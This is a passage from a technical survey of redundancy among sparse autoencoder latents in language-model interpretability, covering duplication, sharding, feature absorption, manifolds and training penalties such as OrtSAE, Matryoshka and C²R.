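3. Keep the pairs whose cosine exceeds a threshold.
4. Run the SAE on text like its training data. For each pair, count how often each latent fires and how often both fire on the same token.

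The counts distinguish pairs of latents that fire on the same tokens, pairs that fire on different tokens, and pairs where one latent fires only on tokens where the other also fires. Pairs with cosines close to −1 are also worth keeping, because latents with opposite directions arise for a different reason.

The threshold has to exceed what chance would produce. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, and the largest cosine between one direction and $n$ others is about

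$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{d}}$$

For $n=8{,}192$ and $d=512$, the formula gives 0.19, which is slightly high; a closer estimate is 0.17. Even the largest cosine among all 34 million pairs in such a dictionary would be about 0.25. A cosine of 0.7 is 16 standard deviations from zero.

Two decoder columns with a cosine similarity above 0.7 almost certainly have some real relationship, although we can't tell from the cosine what it is. Columns may crowd into the directions along which activations vary most, but 8,192 random columns would have to lie within roughly 20 dimensions before a typical column had a neighbour at 0.7.

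One can also set the threshold by experiment. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes "stitching", which moves latents between SAEs of different widths. The study added each latent from a 1,536-latent GPT-2 SAE in turn to a 768-latent one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents whose closest match in the narrow SAE had a cosine below 0.7 tended to lower the error, so they carried new information. Latents with closer matches tended to raise it, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. The study used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma Scope, so the right threshold may differ between families of SAEs.

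### What a duplicate costs

Suppose that two latents with unit-norm columns and a cosine of $r$ always fire together, each with activation $a$. Their activations add $2a$ to the L1 sum. A single latent pointing halfway between them can make the same contribution, and its activation is the length of that contribution:

$$\lVert a v_1+a v_2\rVert_2=a\sqrt{2+2r}$$

| Cosine $r$ | L1 with two latents | L1 after merging | L1 saving | Change in L0 |
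|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2a$ | $2a$ | none | 2 to 1 |
| 0.95 | $2a$ | $1.97a$ | 1% | 2 to 1 |
| 0.7 | $2a$ | $1.84a$ | 8% | 2 to 1 |
| 0 | $2a$ | $1.41a$ | 29% | 2 to 1 |

The L1 penalty therefore does least to discourage duplicates whose directions are most similar. Merging two identical latents doesn't reduce the penalty at all, whereas merging two perpendicular latents that always fire together reduces it by 29%. Merging lowers L0 by 1 in every case. TopK fixes L0, so merging instead lets another latent fire and reduce the reconstruction error.

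The training loss favours merging even less when two latents never fire together. At most one of them is active on any input, so if their directions are identical, merging changes neither L1 nor L0. If their directions are only similar, merging makes the reconstruction less accurate. A direction halfway between the two misses $(1-r)/2$ of each contribution's squared length, where $r$ is the cosine similarity between the original directions. At $r = 0.74$, this is 13%.

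This arithmetic limits Zhang and Wang's argument that sparsity removes latents with matching encoder vectors. They reason that two such latents fire on the same inputs, so one latent could replace both at a lower penalty. This holds for an L0 penalty. For an L1 penalty with unit-norm decoder columns, it holds when the decoder directions differ but fails for exact duplicates, which are the clearest case of redundancy.

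Training may not merge two identical latents even when merging would lower L0. If the two share one contribution, activation can move gradually from one to the other without changing the reconstruction or L0 until the weaker latent is about to stop firing. Before then, no gradient pushes the pair towards merging.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general condition for an L1 penalty with unit-norm columns. His theory assumes the best possible activations instead of those an encoder computes. Any dictionary that small changes can't improve must satisfy the condition. For latents $i$ and $j$ with cosine $r$, let $\mu_j$ be the average activation of $j$ over all inputs, and let $m$ and $M$ be its lowest and highest activations on inputs where $i$ is silent. If $j$ is silent on at least one input, his condition for the pair reduces to

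$$m\;\le\;(1-r)\,\mu_j\;\le\;M$$

Two sparse latents are both inactive on most tokens, so $m$ is zero and the left side holds. The right side requires $j$ to fire at least once without $i$. If $j$ is a near-duplicate that fires only when $i$ does, it fails this requirement, so the pair can't be optimal. An exact duplicate passes because $1-r$ is zero, and an aligned pair passes if its latents fire on different tokens. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a pair that passes may still be unstable. But neither the condition nor the cost table gives a reason for L1 training to remove exact duplicates or aligned latents that fire on different tokens.

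### Redundancy in more than 600 SAEs

Zhang and Wang searched for aligned latents in more than 600 SAEs from seven families, trained on language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They ranked the latents in each SAE by dominance, which is a latent's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs:

$$\bar\rho_i=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{z_i}{\sum_j z_j}\right]$$

In the median SAE, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation, even though the dictionaries held between 4,000 and 128,000 latents.

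Latents were ranked by dominance and split into quarters, and two latents counted as linked if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many links as the average active latent (95% interval 1.51 to 1.74). The ratio exceeded 1 in 71.5% of the SAEs.

Redundancy seems to vary widely between SAEs. In standard ReLU SAEs, 26.1% of the ten most dominant latents belonged to a redundant pair, and the top ten contained 4.7 such pairs on average. That percentage is equivalent to two or three latents per SAE, which could form at most three pairs, so some SAEs must contain large groups of aligned latents while others have few or none.

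Zhang and Wang also tested how well a short description captures each latent, using a score they call DAME (Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation). They sampled latents from every quarter of the ranking and scored each one as follows:

1. A language model reads passages on which the latent fires strongly and writes an explanation.
2. The test divides other passages into low, medium and high groups, according to the latent's own range of activations.
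3. A language model acting as judge sees the explanation and one passage from each group, and ranks the three by expected activation.
4. The score is the share of questions on which the judge gets the whole order right. Guessing would give one in six, or 16.7%.

The ranking avoids a weakness of tests based only on whether a latent fired. If a latent fires on one token in 10,000, a random sample may contain no firings, and then any explanation gets a perfect score if the judge always answers "no".

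The most dominant quarter scored 61.8% on average, and the other three quarters scored 64.1%. This small gap appeared in 65.2% of the SAEs and persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire about equally often. It was 5.9 points for BatchTopK SAEs and 5.1 for TopK SAEs. There was no significant gap for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, which Zhang and Wang suspect had too high an L0 for a fair comparison.

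Any such score depends on the language models that write and judge the explanations. Zhang and Wang therefore trained 210 SAEs on synthetic data with known concepts, which required no judge. They again found that dominant latents were less likely to fire on only one concept.

Both findings matter more than their size suggests, because dominant latents supply most of what a user sees in an attribution.

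### Sharding

Latents with similar decoder directions often have different encoder vectors. In Zhang and Wang's example of feature sharding, the latents for "the" and "its" fire in separate contexts and have a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of 0.21. To check that the shared direction caused their similar effects on the model's output, Zhang and Wang repeated the intervention with control latents that fired about as often but had dissimilar decoder directions. The original pair raised the target word's score by 0.47 more than the controls did.

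Zhang and Wang also give a hypothetical case in which an SAE splits colour among latents that each fire only in some unrelated context, such as gendered language or a particular position in the sentence. One of these latents fires whenever the model uses colour, and a user might think the model is using the context instead.

Sharding doesn't account for most aligned pairs. On average, the two latents fire at largely separate positions in 21.5% of an SAE's aligned pairs, and one latent's positions lie largely inside the other's in 15.3%. If no pair counts as both, the positions overlap only partly in the remaining 63% or so.

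The encoder vectors also test the claim that sparsity removes matching encoders. Among aligned pairs, their average cosine was 0.43 in the dominant quarter and 0.66 in the rest, compared with 0.06 to 0.14 for pairs in general. Many aligned latents therefore have fairly similar encoders, which sparsity has not removed. A redundant latent that fires on 30% of tokens adds 0.3 to L0, while one that fires on one token in 10,000 adds 0.0001. Sparsity therefore puts the most pressure on frequent latents to merge or to fire on different tokens, which could explain why the encoders of dominant pairs are less alike.

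### Splitting and absorption

Many features form a hierarchy. For example, every labrador is a dog, and the word "short" always starts with S. Suppose that a general feature $g$ and a specific feature $s$ are perpendicular, that each has strength 1 when present, and that $s$ never occurs without $g$. Whenever both are present, replacing their two latents with one that points along $g+s$ reduces the L1 sum by 29% and L0 from 2 to 1, as in the last row of the cost table. The separate latents also fail Dorrell's condition at every cosine below 1, because the specific latent never fires without the general one, which makes $M$ zero.

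Feature splitting avoids the double penalty by replacing the general latent with several specific ones. Anthropic reported an early example in *Towards Monosemanticity*, where a latent for base64 text (data written as letters and digits) became three latents in a wider SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. In feature absorption, the general latent remains but does not fire where a specific latent does. Dorrell describes this general latent as another specific category, covering whatever the others don't.

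Split latents share the general feature, which raises the cosine between them. If the shared part is $s$ times as strong as each latent's own part, and all three parts are perpendicular to each other, the cosine is $s^2/(1+s^2)$. It is 0.5 when the shared part is as strong as each latent's own part, and it exceeds 0.7 only when the shared part is more than about 1.5 times as strong. A search with a cosine threshold of 0.7 will therefore miss many splits.

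In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use labelled concepts to find splits instead. They train a classifier on the $k$ latents that best identify a concept, then add one more latent. If F1 rises by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split. In one Gemma Scope SAE, F1 for "starts with L" jumped when a second latent was added, because one latent fires on lowercase "l" and the other on uppercase "L". They don't think such a split is necessarily harmful, since both latents are easy to identify and some users may want the finer distinction. SAEs with a lower L0 had more splits.

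Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues first produced it in a toy model with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four. They then let feature 1 occur only alongside feature 0, without changing how often feature 1 occurred. The latent for feature 0 did not activate when feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became the sum of both features. The latents for the other two features were unaffected.

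Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. One latent appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead. Its decoder direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe on the activations. That is about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the effect disappeared.

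A cosine of 0.12 is invisible to a search with a threshold of 0.7, so absorption needs a test of its own. Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test has five steps:

1. Give the model a word and ask for its first letter. Train a probe to read that letter from the model's activation on the word.
2. Find the latent, or the group of split latents, that best identifies each letter.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these latents are silent.
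4. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those words. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and exceeds the next latent's effect by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of words that the probe classified correctly.

The cosine requirement is weak on its own. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, a random direction has about a 12% chance of having a cosine above 0.025, so most of the test's selectivity must come from the requirement on the ablation effect. The test also misses cases in which several latents absorb a feature together, or in which the general latent fires weakly instead of not firing. It stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the first letter to a later token. Chanin and colleagues therefore think their rates are probably underestimates, and the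 test covers only one kind of concept.

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in sparser SAEs and in wider ones, which hedge less.

Complete absorption stops the general latent from firing wherever the specific one fires. Such a pair would therefore fall among the 21.5% that fire apart, if its cosine were high enough to count. Zhang and Wang instead associate absorption with pairs in which one latent's firing positions lie inside the other's, but in those pairs absorption is either absent or only partial.

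*C²R* (2026), which proposes a new training penalty, attributes both splitting and absorption to sparsity objectives that treat each input separately. This fits the toy model. The loss is a sum over inputs, and no term rewards an SAE for using the same latent for the S in "short" and the S in "sun".

Dorrell looked for forbidden hierarchies in an SAE trained on GPT-2. Its 3,700 active latents form about 14 million ordered pairs, and he found no pair that broke his condition. This is weaker evidence than the number of pairs suggests, because $(1-r)\mu_j$ is tiny for a rare latent, and a single token on which it fires alone is usually enough to pass. Violations did appear when Dorrell ran the SAE on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code, so the test can fail. A latent that fires on French loan words in English text fired throughout French text, including every time a latent for "as"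 and "like" fired. The firing counts in a duplicate search can therefore change with the text, and a pair that looks nested on unfamiliar data may not be nested on the training data.

### Latents made of several parts

Sparsity can also favour combining independent features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* gives the example of three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so a wide SAE may learn "blue square" instead of "blue" and "square".

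The study tested for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. The meta-SAE expressed each latent's direction as a sum of about four "meta-latents" on average. For example, it decomposed a latent for Einstein into meta-latents for scientist, Germany and famous person, among others. Many meta-latents resembled latents in narrower SAEs, which suggests that single latents in wide SAEs often combine concepts that narrower SAEs represent separately.

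Latents like these can overlap substantially without looking redundant. If each latent is the sum of four equally strong, perpendicular parts, two latents that share one part have a cosine similarity of 0.25, two that share two parts have 0.5, and two that share three have 0.75. A pairwise search for similarities above 0.7 would therefore miss the pairs that share only one or two parts.

The meta-SAE result is evidence against treating the latents of a wide SAE as indivisible, but it does not show that the network itself builds Einstein from those parts. A meta-SAE has its own sparsity rule, and it would also find common parts if the network stored whole concepts near related ones. The study concludes that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommends trying several widths for a given task.

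Dorrell's theory gives no natural width at which splitting must end. If two latents fire on an input, a new latent pointing at that input can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. With enough latents, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point. Fewer can suffice when many points lie on the same ray from the decoder's offset, or lie so close to the offset that encoding them would increase the L1 penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error. If a dictionary already meets his conditions, adding a latent stops helping once the length of every input's reconstruction error is below a limit set by the L1 penalty.

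### Curved and multidimensional features

Some features take up more than one dimension. For example, a model may represent the days of the week as points on a circle. An SAE can represent such a feature, often called a feature manifold, with many latents, each covering a small part of it.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points around a circle. Additional latents kept lowering the loss slightly, by covering the circle in shorter arcs, and the circle could accommodate dozens before the loss levelled off. If the latents are evenly spaced, neighbours have a cosine of 0.71 with 8 latents and 0.97 with 24. In a search, they would appear as a ring of linked latents. (Rotating the whole ring leaves the loss unchanged, so another training run could place every latent elsewhere.)

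Latents that crowd onto a manifold are unavailable for other features. Michaud and colleagues model this by supposing that the $i$-th most common feature is present on a share of inputs proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the loss on a feature to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that receive any latents grows with the dictionary size $N$ only as

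$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, an SAE a hundred times as wide finds only 40 times as many features. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features because a single manifold took up so many of the latents.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this badly. When their artificial data varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped adding arcs early. The shape of a ReLU latent's firing region probably explains this. A latent that fires within 15° of its direction on points at distance 1 will, with the same threshold, fire within 61° at distance 2 and never at distance 0.5, so it can't cover a narrow wedge. Michaud and colleagues suggest that manifolds may not be a problem if real features vary in the same way, but don't know whether real features do.

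Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a lower bound on the number of latents. Suppose that a feature fills part of a $D$-dimensional space at distance $t$ from the origin, and that at most $k$ latents may fire on it, where $k$ is smaller than $D$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$, an SAE needs at least a constant times

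$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}$$

latents. For a circle of radius 1 with one active latent, an error of at most 0.1 takes 32 evenly spaced latents, and an error of 0.05 takes 63. If two latents may fire, three directions at 120° can reconstruct the whole circle exactly. A low L0 can therefore multiply the latents devoted to one feature.

An L1 penalty favours extra directions even when a few would be enough. Reconstructing a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular latents, adds 1.41 to the L1 sum if those two latents are used, but only 1 if a single latent points straight at it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a direction lowers the expected loss when the activations are optimal and the penalty isn't too strong. They don't extend this result to TopK.

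Their alternative, SASA, replaces single directions with groups that each span a small subspace, and limits how many groups can be active. For the names of months in Mistral-7B, they selected 77 latents from an ordinary SAE and 8 groups from SASA. One of those groups contained the whole ring of months in calendar order. Comparing these counts exaggerates the difference, since each group has several coordinates. On GPT-2 with matched budgets, SASA had less absorption but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

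### Opposite pairs

Standard SAEs don't allow negative activations. If the network uses both ends of an axis, for instance to represent early and late positions in a sentence, the SAE needs one latent for each end. The two latents' decoder directions have a cosine similarity near −1, and the latents rarely if ever need to fire together.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found many pairs with opposite directions among dense latents, which they define as latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They multiplied the cosine between two latents' encoder vectors by the cosine between their decoder directions, and took each latent's highest product with any other. Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Near-identical latents would also score highly, but Sun and colleagues observed none among the dense latents. This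 makes sense, since a duplicate that fires so often would add a lot to L0.

To test whether SAE training had created the dense latents, researchers removed the subspace these latents span from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2b and trained a new SAE. It learned far fewer dense latents than an SAE trained after removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents. Some dense latents also have identifiable functions, such as tracking position in the text or regulating how confident the model's predictions are. The axes therefore seem to exist in the model's activations, even though the SAE needs two latents to represent each one.

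Dorrell solves the one-dimensional case exactly. With a weak L1 penalty, a variable that is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs needs one latent, and any other variable needs two latents with opposite directions. The best offset is the variable's median, so each latent in a pair fires on at most half of the inputs. Sun and colleagues likewise describe dense latents as firing on 10% to 50% of tokens.

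*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) removes the need for pairs of opposite latents by keeping the $k$ activations that are largest in absolute value, with their signs. For example, one latent is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". Across four language models, AbsTopK generally reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU at the same sparsity. It also did better at steering. On one layer of Qwen3-4B, it raised a safety score from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for TopK, and reduced the model's general knowledge slightly less.

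These results don't measure redundancy, and using signed latents may save few columns. Sun and colleagues' figures for layer 25 imply that dense latents make up about 0.75% of the dictionary, so merging all of them into signed latents would free less than 0.4% of the columns. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues studied also stored unrelated features in opposite directions to save space, and a signed latent could wrongly treat two such features as ends of one axis.

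### Which overlaps are faults

Most of these patterns combine something real in the network with something that the SAE's objective adds.

| Pattern in the search | Likely cause | What the network contributes | What the SAE adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine near 1, same tokens | Duplication | One feature | A wasted latent |
| High cosine, separate tokens, same effect on the output | Sharding | One direction | Contexts that divide it |
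| Medium or high cosine, narrower meanings | Splitting | Related features | Loss of the general latent |
| Low positive cosine, general latent silent where the specific one fires | Absorption | A hierarchy | Gaps in the general latent |
| A ring or chain of high cosines | Manifold | A multidimensional feature | The number of pieces |
| Cosine near −1, firing apart | Opposite pair | A two-way axis | A second column |

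Duplicates and absorption are problems for almost any user. Duplicates divide the attribution for one feature among several latents, and absorption stops a latent from firing on some inputs that fit its apparent meaning. An opposite pair is harmless once the user knows to read the two latents together. Whether splits and manifold pieces are a problem depends on the task. Someone who wants to detect all base64 text needs the general latent, while someone studying how a model handles digits may prefer the split latents.

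The boundary between sharding and splitting is blurred. One could equally describe the latents for "the" and "its" as a split determiner feature, since the words differ in meaning. At a cosine of 0.74, each direction also has a component of length 0.67 perpendicular to the other. A direct test would add only the difference, $v_1-v_2$, to the model's activations. If this hardly changes the output across a wide range of prompts, the network makes little use of the distinction and the pair is redundant. Otherwise, merging the latents would discard something the network uses.

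## Training objectives that discourage overlap

The usual ways of enforcing sparsity in an SAE do little to remove near-duplicate latents, and they encourage absorption. Several groups have therefore changed the training objective. Some penalise small angles between decoder directions. Others train part of the dictionary to reconstruct the input by itself, compare how latents fire across a batch, or select latents one at a time. These changes act on different kinds of overlap, so one that separates near-parallel directions may not remove absorption.

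### Penalties on decoder directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise each latent for the cosine between its decoder direction and the nearest other direction:

$$L_{\text{nearest}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j\neq i}\cos(v_i,v_j)\Big)^2$$

They multiply this by 0.25 and add it to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, add up the squared dot products of all pairs instead:

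$$L_{\text{pairs}}=\sum_{i<j}\langle v_i,v_j\rangle^2$$

The unit-norm columns $v_1=(1,\,0)$, $v_2=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $v_3=(-0.8,\,0.6)$ have cosines of 0.6 for $v_1$ and $v_2$, −0.8 for $v_1$ and $v_3$, and 0 for $v_2$ and $v_3$.

| Column | Largest cosine with another column | Squared |
|---|---|---|
| $v_1$ | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| $v_2$ | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| $v_3$ | 0 | 0 |

The nearest-neighbour penalty is the average of the last column, 0.24. The all-pairs penalty is $0.36+0.64+0=1$. Reversing $v_3$ to $(0.8,\,-0.6)$ raises the nearest-neighbour penalty to 0.55 but leaves the all-pairs penalty at 1. OrtSAE therefore allows the opposite pairs that an SAE needs to represent both directions of an axis, whereas the all-pairs penalty penalises them like near-duplicates.

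Both penalties push less on the closest pairs of columns than on some pairs that are further apart. The squared cosine of the angle $\theta$ between two unit-norm columns changes with $\theta$ at a rate of magnitude $\sin 2\theta$, which is largest at 45°, where the cosine is 0.71. At a cosine of 0.99 the rate is only 28% of that maximum, and for exact duplicates it is zero.

Comparing every pair of latents at every training step takes a lot of compute. Korznikov and colleagues shuffle the latents at each step, divide them into eight chunks of 8,192, and look for nearest neighbours only within each chunk. This cuts the number of comparisons to an eighth, and if the chunk size stays fixed, doubling the dictionary only doubles the number of comparisons. Any two latents share a chunk on about one step in eight, or roughly 30,000 times in a run of 244,000 steps. They also tried computing the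 penalty every fifth step with five times the weight, and most results changed by only 1–2%.

Miller and colleagues draw 1,024 columns at random at each step and penalise only the pairs among them. A given pair comes up about once in 4,096 steps, so this method acts far more slowly on any particular near-duplicate.

The all-pairs penalty can break up clusters of aligned latents, but it can hardly make the dictionary as a whole more spread out than a set of random directions. By the averaged form of the Welch bound, 65,536 unit-norm columns in 2,304 dimensions have an average squared cosine between pairs at least 96% as large as that of random directions.

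#### What OrtSAE gains

Korznikov and colleagues trained their main SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in BatchTopK SAEs, and close to its value at random initialisation. At an L0 of 70, absorption was 65% lower. Explained variance was also slightly lower.

The abstract also reports 9% more distinct features. This figure is the share of OrtSAE's latents that had no counterpart in the BatchTopK SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.2; the share of BatchTopK latents with no such counterpart in OrtSAE was 1.5%. This shows that the penalty moved some latents to new directions, but not that the network uses those directions.

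In one example, a BatchTopK SAE latent fired only on the token "Queen". Its direction was close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles in general. The BatchTopK latent had apparently absorbed the general concept, and OrtSAE's penalty had helped to separate the two.

#### Fewer side effects from interventions?

Miller and colleagues want to change one latent without disturbing the others. Suppose that one reads each latent by taking the dot product of the activation with its decoder direction. Pushing latent $j$ by an amount $\delta$ then changes the reading of latent $k$ by $\delta\cos(v_j,v_k)$, and the total squared disturbance is

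$$\delta^2\sum_{k\neq j}\cos(v_j,v_k)^2$$

Their theorem uses this quantity to bound the error in the model's output after an intervention. For 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the sum averages at least 27.4, compared with 28.4 for random directions, so the bound stays large even for the best possible dictionary. The theorem also assumes that latents are read much like they would be by a tied encoder with no sparsity rule, whereas in the TopK SAE they use, most of those small disturbances never activate a latent.

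The experiment started from a trained SAE for Gemma-2-2b with 65,536 latents and 20 active per token. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned it on mathematical problems with the penalty, froze its decoder, inserted it after layer 13, and fine-tuned the language model around it. In 30 word problems, they then replaced the latent for one male first name with the latent for another, using every ordered pair of 12 names. The model wrote the new name in 62.2% of cases without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Its accuracy on the problems did not change significantly.

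Unlike a lower cosine, this is direct evidence about interventions. However, the two weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on two measures of side effects. One is how much of the original answer survives the swap, which was 76.3% without a penalty, 74.6% and 73.0% with the weaker penalties, and 77.3% with the strongest. The confidence intervals cover variation between examples but not between training runs, so the small gain at the strongest setting could come from the particular run. Changing a name also leaves the arithmetic untouched, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, which makes it an easy case for isolation.

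#### Penalising composites

A penalty on pairs of latents, like a pairwise search, can miss a latent made of several parts. *MetaSAEs* (2026) addresses this by training a meta-SAE together with the main SAE and penalising decoder columns that the meta-SAE can reconstruct from a few parts. Two related latents may then keep a moderate cosine similarity as long as neither is a sparse combination of other directions. This method requires training a second SAE, and the penalty depends on that SAE's width and sparsity.

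### Making a small part of the dictionary reconstruct the input

Matryoshka training, named after the nested Russian dolls, changes the reconstruction task and leaves the angles alone. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) chooses a series of increasing dictionary sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_n$ and asks the first $m_i$ latents to reconstruct the input without the rest:

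$$L_{\text{nested}}=\sum_{i}\lVert x-\hat{x}_{m_i}\rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_{m_i}$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m_i$ latents. The first latents contribute to every term, so they have to be useful on many inputs, and later latents can specialise.

To see how this counters absorption, suppose that "dog" and "labrador" are perpendicular features of strength 1, and that "labrador" never occurs without "dog". The smallest prefix contains the latent for "dog" but not the one for "labrador". An input with both features can be encoded in two ways.

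| | "Dog" latent fires | "Dog" latent absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error of the full SAE | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error of the prefix | 1 | 2 |

Ordinary SAE training favours the right-hand column because it needs one fewer latent. Matryoshka training adds 1 to the loss for that choice, so absorption lowers the total loss only if another latent, put in the freed place, reduces the summed error by more than 1.

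Matryoshka SAEs discourage absorption between two latents only when a prefix boundary separates them. If both latents are in the last block, every prefix contains either both or neither, so absorption incurs no extra penalty. The prefixes can be fixed or drawn at random for each batch, and random prefixes can place a boundary between any two latents.

Matryoshka SAEs take about 50% longer to train than traditional SAEs, according to Korznikov and colleagues, and their small prefixes are prone to hedging. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents appear across training runs or sparsity levels.

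#### Explicit hierarchies

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from general to specific but does not record which specific latent belongs to which general one. Two other designs build that relation into the SAE.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder with top-level latents and low-level latents beneath them. Training penalises the error of the top level on its own, so that top-level latents carry meaning themselves. A "bi-orthogonality" penalty also pushes each top-level latent's encoder vector towards a right angle with the decoder directions of the other top-level latents. The stated aim is to prevent duplicates, such as several latents for "dog".

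The bi-orthogonality penalty reduces leakage more than overlap. Decoder directions $(1,\,0)$ and $(0.6,\,0.8)$ have a cosine of 0.6, but the encoder vectors $(1,\,-0.75)$ and $(0,\,1.25)$ bring the penalty to zero. This is impossible for exact duplicates, since any encoder vector responds equally to both. As two distinct directions get closer, the encoder vectors must get longer to keep the penalty at zero, reaching a length of about 7 at a cosine of 0.99 in two dimensions. The penalty therefore discourages near-duplicates but allows moderate overlap. In the paper's experiments, it also greatly reduced the number of latents that never contributed to a reconstruction.

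Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, assign each specific latent a parent and allow it to fire only when its parent does:

$$z_i^{*}=\begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_{\text{parent}(i)}^{*}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Latents at the top level have no parent and fire freely. The loss sums the reconstruction errors after each level, as in Matryoshka training. A child latent can't completely absorb its assigned parent, because it can't fire when the parent is inactive. A specific latent could still absorb a general one that isn't its parent.

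The gate alone doesn't produce sensible families of latents. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for political words such as "Republican" that fired only where a latent for times and dates was also weakly active. A search based on joint firing would classify it as a child of the time latent. The researchers exclude this pair by also requiring the decoder directions of both parent and child to align with the concept that the child detects, which they estimate with a linear classifier.

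Fixed families can leave many children attached to parents that rarely fire. Tree SAE therefore reassigns children during training:

1. Add up the loss on the inputs where each possible parent fires.
2. Allocate places for children one at a time, each to the parent with the most loss per child.
3. Move children that haven't fired for 10 million tokens into the places available.

On layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 latents and L0 from 32 to 80, Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka SAEs and roughly matched them on absorption and splitting. Child latents with the same parent also overlapped little, firing together less than 3% of the time. But the design still left many more latents dead than other SAEs, and Cao and colleagues doubt that better reallocation can solve this. They suggest replacing the all-or-nothing gate with a softer one.

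### Comparing latents across a batch

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add a term computed over a whole batch of inputs instead of one input at a time. Let $Z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations on all the inputs in a batch, let $j(i)$ be the latent with the nearest decoder direction, and let $\rho_i$ be the cosine between the two, or zero if that is negative. The added loss is

$$L_{\text{C²R}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^2\big(\lVert Z_i\rVert_2+\lVert Z_{j(i)}\rVert_2\big)$$

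Suppose a feature is present at strength 1 on 200 inputs in a batch, and the latents involved have the same decoder direction.

| How the SAE represents the feature | Active latents per input | Total L1 | Sum of the lengths of the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent fires on all 200 inputs | 1 | 200 | 14.1 |
| Two latents fire on 100 inputs each | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Two latents fire together at half strength | 2 | 200 | 14.1 |

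The middle row shows sharding. Neither L0 nor L1 penalises it, but the sum in the last column is 41% higher than with one latent, so minimising that sum discourages sharding in a way that other sparsity rules do not. In the bottom row, duplicates always fire together in the same proportion, and the sum is no higher than with one latent. The factor $\rho_i^2$ can still push these duplicates apart unless they are identical. Jin and colleagues' abstract describes the method as penalising joint firing, but by this arithmetic it penalises separate firing more.

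C²R also needs unit-norm columns, because its sums depend on activation size and an SAE could otherwise lower them by rescaling.

For absorption, Jin and colleagues model a specific latent that takes over a share $\alpha$ of a general feature. They show that the sum of the lengths falls as $\alpha$ falls, provided that

$$\alpha\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B}+1}$$

where $A$ is the total squared activation of the general feature on inputs where it occurs alone, and $B$ is that of the specific part on the others. In their SAEs, the median $A/B$ was about 82, which puts the limit at 10%. Below that, the sum of the lengths would favour slightly more absorption. The full penalty still falls, because $\rho_i^2$ reaches zero only when the specific latent contains none of the general feature. Of 4,555 absorption pairs that Jin and colleagues examined, 88.1% satisfied the condition.

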